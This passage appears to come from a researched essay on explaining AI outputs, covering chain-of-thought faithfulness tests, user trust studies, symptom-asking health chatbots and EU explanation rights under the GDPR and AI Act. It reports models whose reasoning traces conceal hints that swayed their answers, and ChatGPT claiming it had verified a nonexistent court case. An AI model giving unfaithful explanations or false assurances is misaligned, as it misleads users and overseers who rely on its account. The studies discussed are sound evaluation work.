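The Oxford percentages are therefore a poor guide to how people would do with today's models. But more medical knowledge alone would not fix the first problem, since a model can't consider a symptom that nobody has mentioned. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar point about medical benchmarks, which usually start after someone has turned a patient's vague worry into a clear description.

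### An explanation is another output

A user who doubts a model's advice can ask for its reasons. MYCIN answered such questions by displaying the rule it was applying. A language model generates its answer the same way it generated the advice. The answer may give good medical reasons for staying at home, but nothing guarantees that those reasons led to the advice.

Many recent models also write out a series of steps before they answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Because a trace comes before the answer and can influence it, it may seem more trustworthy than a justification written afterwards. But it can still leave out factors that affected the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the trace instead of the full trace. The summary could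 add errors of its own.

Researchers test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing something and seeing what happens to the answer, because they can't simply look up the model's real reasons and compare them with the explanation.

One test adds a hint to the question. Suppose a man describes a sudden, severe headache and adds that his wife thinks it is stress. The model advises rest and explains that he has no fever. If the model advises an ambulance when the researcher removes the remark about his wife, and this happens consistently, the remark affected the advice and the explanation should have mentioned it. Over many questions, the researcher can calculate

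disclosure rate = (answers the hint changed, where the explanation mentions the hint) / (all answers the hint changed)

If hints change 40 answers and the explanations mention the hint in ten of those cases, the rate is 25%.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models questions that contained hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39% of the time. Both rates are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

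Another test is to cut the trace short or insert a mistake, then have the model continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the written steps. Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that answers depended heavily on the trace in some tasks and hardly at all in others. However, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the trace is unfaithful, because the model may have detected the inserted mistake and disregarded it.

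Neither test can show that a whole explanation is faithful. A model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out an influence that nobody thought to test. Readers can't easily tell whether an explanation is faithful either. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw a single response trusted it equally whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful.

### Which explanations led people to accept wrong answers

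An unfaithful explanation could still help someone decide whether an answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this by asking 125 people who had finished high school to judge answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

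There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, one also saw the full reasoning trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards, which argued either for the answer or both for and against it. The researchers defined *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

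| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Showing people the case for and against an answer helped them most in rejecting wrong ones, and showing them a one-sided case led them to accept the most. This fits the proposal to show people evidence on both sides instead of defending a recommendation.

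Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations improve people's judgement. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the trace or the two-sided explanation, and 53.8% with the answer alone.

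The differences are also too small for firm conclusions. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could easily produce the seven-point gap between the two-sided case and no explanation. The main report of the experiment gives no significance tests. The two-sided case lost its advantage on problems that people said they could not solve, where false trust was slightly lower with the trace (43.9%) than with the two-sided case (45.9%).

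After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided cases but only 56.5% of the traces. The traces at least came from DeepSeek R1, the model that gave the answer, while a different model wrote the one-sided cases after seeing that answer, so those cases could not show how R1 had reached it. People's feeling that they understand a model's reasoning is therefore no sign that the explanation is faithful.

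Finding a trace helpful did not mean the answer was correct. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right about whether it was correct 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 36% and 67%. Traces for wrong answers may have been harder to follow, so confusion could have been a useful warning.

### How often people question an answer

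Participants in these experiments had to judge every answer, but users at home can carry on without doing so. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 98,007 real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, the latest from October 2025. They looked at 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these, the user *checked* the answer, for example by asking for a source, or *challenged* it by disputing it or offering a correction. In the rest, the user proceeded without visibly questioning it.

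The answers seldom gave people sources they could check. About 32% mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address, although some sources may have been lost when the conversations were saved. An answer that mentions "official guidance" without a link seems supported, but the user can't follow it to a source. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

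The table shows how features of an answer were associated with the reply. A value of 1.83 means that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 83% higher when the feature was present, after adjusting for topic, answer length and other differences.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
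| Suggests verifying the information | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Mentions an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |

(The figures for web addresses come from a model with less detailed adjustments.) Of these cues, only uncertainty was clearly linked more to checking than to challenging, and the difference was small. It was larger in technical help, where users were somewhat more likely to check an uncertain answer and less likely to challenge it. When people were looking for information, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was almost three times as high as usual after a partial refusal.

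These are associations, so they don't show that adding a link or a disclaimer would make people more careful. Links may appear more often in answers to questions that people would have checked anyway. The features of an answer predicted users' next actions poorly, and the topic and purpose of the conversation predicted them slightly better.

Conversations varied widely around this average. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant replies, users questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help than in writing tasks, perhaps because users can tell something is wrong when code doesn't run. A patient may not notice bad advice until it is too late.

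Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were wrong, so a rate of 28.7% could be too low or too high. They also used a language model to classify the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checks and challenges it identified, but nobody measured how many it missed. The figures leave out people who left after an answer, and may count those who checked it elsewhere as having accepted it.

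In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people and found that 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they learned, and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines and health websites. Some people may not have checked the advice because they did not intend to follow it.

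### Letting the model ask the questions

If people leave out important symptoms, the model could ask for them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, who described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. In one version the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. Two versions asked the standard questions that doctors learn, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and the researchers counted the chatbot as correct if its list of up to five possible diagnoses included that one.

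The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Which questions they asked seemed to matter less. The versions that asked standard questions were correct 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, but Breda and colleagues note that all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead.

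This is good evidence that questions can fix the first failure in the Oxford study, but it doesn't show that they fix the second, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses and not what the user concluded from it. A user who reads five possible diagnoses still has to work out which to take seriously, and Oxford participants did this poorly with only two or three. Breda and colleagues also found the chatbot more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, but those doctors could not ask their own questions.

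Asking good questions is a separate skill from diagnosis. *MentalHospital* (2026) found that the best language models scored higher than human experts on diagnostic rigour in simulated psychiatric consultations, but lower on interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). The experts gathered information more efficiently.

People also have to answer the AI's questions. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies in which people discussed their own health questions with an AI. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before giving any answer. In the second, the AI gave long answers with questions placed among or after them, and only one of ten participants answered any of those questions directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider."

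The researchers then put the questions in the main column of the screen and the current answer in a separate column. In the final study, 130 people tried this design and an ordinary chatbot. They rated the new design as more helpful and better suited to their situation, and answered its questions more often, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The study measured satisfaction, not whether the information was right or led to better decisions, and it can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the layout.

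### Guessing what the user believes

Asking patients about their symptoms does not correct their mistaken ideas about what those symptoms mean. When an Oxford participant asked whether a problem could be related to stress, the question suggested that they already suspected stress. A model that detected this could explain which symptoms stress would not account for, instead of only confirming that stress was possible. Sayres and colleagues note that human experts do something similar when a question rests on a false assumption. Software can do this too. The Explanation Navigator corrected people's misreadings of credit charts, but its designers had studied the likely misreadings in advance, and patients can be wrong in many more ways.

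Some indirect evidence suggests that language models have a poor picture of ordinary users. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, told to act as someone without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and found different scenarios hard. Their choices of a course of action were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. Playing a patient is a different task from working out what a real one believes during a conversation, and newer models may be better at both.

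A wrong guess about what the user believes could make things worse, because the model would argue against a belief the user doesn't hold and leave the real misunderstanding uncorrected. In the studies by Sayres and colleagues, some participants had to correct the AI when its questions were based on something untrue about them. Asking users what they think the problem is and what they plan to do would be safer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes testing whether models correct unsafe plans, which would address the stage at which the Oxford participants lost the most correct answers.

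## A Swedish employment service and an Austrian credit score: explanation as a duty

A jobseeker refused support by an employment office, or a customer refused a contract by a phone company, can't ignore the decision the way someone can ignore a chatbot's medical advice if they doubt it. European Union (EU) law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. It will also require organisations that use AI in sensitive areas to make sure someone can overrule it.

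### Ten factors without their effects

In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced a tool that recommends what support a newly registered jobseeker should get. A neural network trained on earlier jobseekers' records predicts the probability that the person will find work within six months, and the recommendation follows from that prediction. Caseworkers have to use the tool. Berman reports that the only explanation they get is a list of ten factors that influenced the assessment, such as the person's time out of work and home city. The list doesn't show how each factor contributed.

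In interviews, officials at the agency called the tool a "black box". A caseworker said that one sometimes "cannot really understand what tilts the scale", for example after a "no".

This makes it hard for a caseworker to act on a specific reason for disagreeing with the tool. Suppose it gives two jobseekers the same 40% chance of finding work and lists the same ten factors for both. The first person's city raised the prediction by 15 points, and the second's lowered it by 15. Both are about to move to a town with average prospects. If the other factors stay the same, the first person's chance should fall to 25% and the second's rise to 55%. The caseworker knows about the moves but can't tell from the lists which way to correct either prediction.

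A caseworker can still reject a recommendation because of what they learned from meeting the jobseeker. The interviews do not show how often caseworkers did this, or how often they were right to. Showing them the size and direction of each factor's effect would give them specific points to dispute, but it might also make them more compliant. In the loan-approval experiment, people who could see such figures followed wrong advice more often than people who got no explanation.

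### A refusal over €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to provide this information.

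The agency argued that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough. It had sent her a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. CK still received nothing more, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so she sued again. The Vienna court asked an expert what information she would need. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

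The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*) that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The GDPR also lets people contest an automated decision, give their own view of it and have a human step in. The CJEU reasoned that the right to an explanation exists because people can't use these other rights properly without first understanding the reasons for the decision.

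The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and must show which personal data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The complexity of the system is no excuse for not explaining it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

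The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score CK received, the agency has to explain the difference. The ruling on formulas involves a trade-off, because a formula is hard for most people to use but lets an expert check the company's account. CK had already received a simple summary that seemed to be false. The court also objected only to *complex* formulas. The model used to reject Ines fits into a paragraph, so her lender could perhaps satisfy the court by sending her that paragraph.

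### How different data would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, though a curve or a set of examples might also fit the wording. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide what was sufficient and did not specify which changes a company should describe.

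That choice matters to someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose Ines's lender recorded a missed payment by mistake. Without the mistake, her predicted risk would be 22% and she would get the loan. If the lender's letter told her only that she would have got the loan with an income of €2,600, it would be true, but it would encourage her to earn more instead of correcting the record. She could find the mistake if the letter also listed the data about her, which the GDPR entitles her to see.

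The most useful change to mention may even be one the person can't make. The expert named sex as an example of data that might have gone into CK's score. Learning that she would have passed the credit check if she were a man would have given CK strong grounds for a complaint, but Martens and colleagues warned that a lender could leave out this kind of counterfactual.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the right probably doesn't apply.

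The EU's AI Act fills much of that gap. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems in most of the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education and credit assessment. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, and the person must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

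Because Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role, Ines's lender would have to do more than explain the model's reasoning. It would also have to tell her how the prediction was used in the decision, which might include whether the officer was free to approve her anyway.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wants a broad reading of this right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that the CJEU's reasoning about the GDPR should also apply to the AI Act. An explanation would then have to help people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they could complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants organisations to explain important decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse one. These are proposals for official guidelines, and they go further than the wording of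 Article 86.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who use them can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles come close to requiring that these people have a good mental model of the system and the power to act on it. A caseworker would find it difficult to interpret the output correctly from the Swedish list of factors. Better explanations might not be enough either, since clinicians in the *JAMA* study followed a biased model even when heatmaps showed that it relied on the wrong part of the image.

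### When the duties apply

In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed some of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Explain a fully automated decision (GDPR) | Already applies |
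| Explain a decision based on high-risk AI (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Human oversight of Annex III systems (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act duties for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An organisation could argue that until then it has nothing to explain under Article 86. Someone refused a loan could reply that lawmakers postponed specific sections of the Act and that Article 86 is not in them.

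The Act applies to high-risk systems put into service before the December 2027 date only if their design changes significantly after it. Read literally, this rule would let a private lender keep using an old credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, though the GDPR would still cover fully automated refusals. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If the Swedish tool counts as high-risk and its design stays the same, caseworkers might not get the Act's protections until ten years after the tool was introduced.

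The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### What affected people want to know

These laws leave open what information people need. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people with little or no experience of AI decide what to ask. Twelve considered a system for predicting Austrian jobseekers' chances of finding work. A private company had developed it for the country's employment agency, which never put it into use. The other twelve considered a wristband that detects when an older person falls and records their movement and sleep. Participants included jobseekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers.

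Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system. Before voting, they could question a researcher for 30 minutes. Halfway through, they received a list of questions that AI designers and developers had helped compile. Participants asked many of their technical questions only after receiving the list.

| Subject of the questions | Jobseeker system | Wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts the system considers | 28 | 3 |
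| How the organisation would test and introduce it | 13 | 6 |
| How it would affect relations between people | 13 | 1 |
| What it can do | 4 | 30 |
| How to operate it | 1 | 30 |

People also asked 18 questions about the reasons for introducing the systems, mostly about the jobseeker system. One jobseeker wanted to know whether there was a right of appeal. Feature importance and counterfactuals can't answer either kind of question, because they describe how a model's inputs affect its output, not what an institution intends or allows.

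Schmude and colleagues conclude that people who see high risks ask about the intentions behind a system, while people who see low risks ask how it works. Participants generally saw the wristband as low-risk and beneficial, and 11 of the 12 voted for it. Views of the jobseeker system varied widely, with five votes for, six against and one abstention. But the two products are very different, and people may have asked how to charge the wristband because it has a battery, whatever they thought of its risks. A better test would compare people who disagree about the risks of the same system.

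The answers did not reliably make people feel better informed. Self-rated understanding rose for four participants and fell for six, one of whom said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Nine participants became more confident in their vote. Nobody tested what participants had learned, so a lower rating could mean that someone understood the system better but had become more realistic about how much they understood.

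### A written notice or a chance to ask

On one reading, a written notice can meet the duty to the person affected. The CJEU requires concise information in an accessible form and doesn't mention conversation. A letter telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be enough, and it would leave a record that a court can compare with what the system did. The right to ask did little for CK, who spent years using it and got an answer that seemed to be wrong. Software that answers questions could also give wrong answers. Berman recounts how American lawyers asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and confirmed that the case existed, but the case did not exist.

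The other reading starts from the explanation's purpose, which is to let a particular person contest a particular decision. Someone who writes a notice in advance has to guess what that person will misunderstand. When Ines assumed that paying late would erase her missed payment, only a conversation revealed the mistake. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, an employment counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant. The researcher replied that it also stood in for where a person lived, and the counsellor called that "quite discriminatory". A notice could have used the official label without prompting any objection. The Swedish tool names city of residence openly, but a caseworker can't tell from the list how it counted.

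The first reading fits the wording of the law better, and the second fits its purpose. A company could satisfy both readings by sending a notice that lists the person's data, the main reasons and several possible changes, and by naming someone who will answer further questions in writing. This would still leave out people who don't know what to ask. Several of Schmude and colleagues' participants felt they were missing something but couldn't say what, and one asked the researcher whether they would have voted yes. A company could reach some of these people by asking them to check their data and say what they think led to the decision.

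The oversight duty is harder to meet with written explanations. A jobseeker needs to understand one decision, but a caseworker has to judge many and needs to know which kinds of jobseeker the tool tends to get wrong. Even a perfect explanation of each recommendation would not show that. The employment service would have to compare the tool's predictions with who later found work, tell caseworkers where the errors were, and give them the time and authority to act on them.
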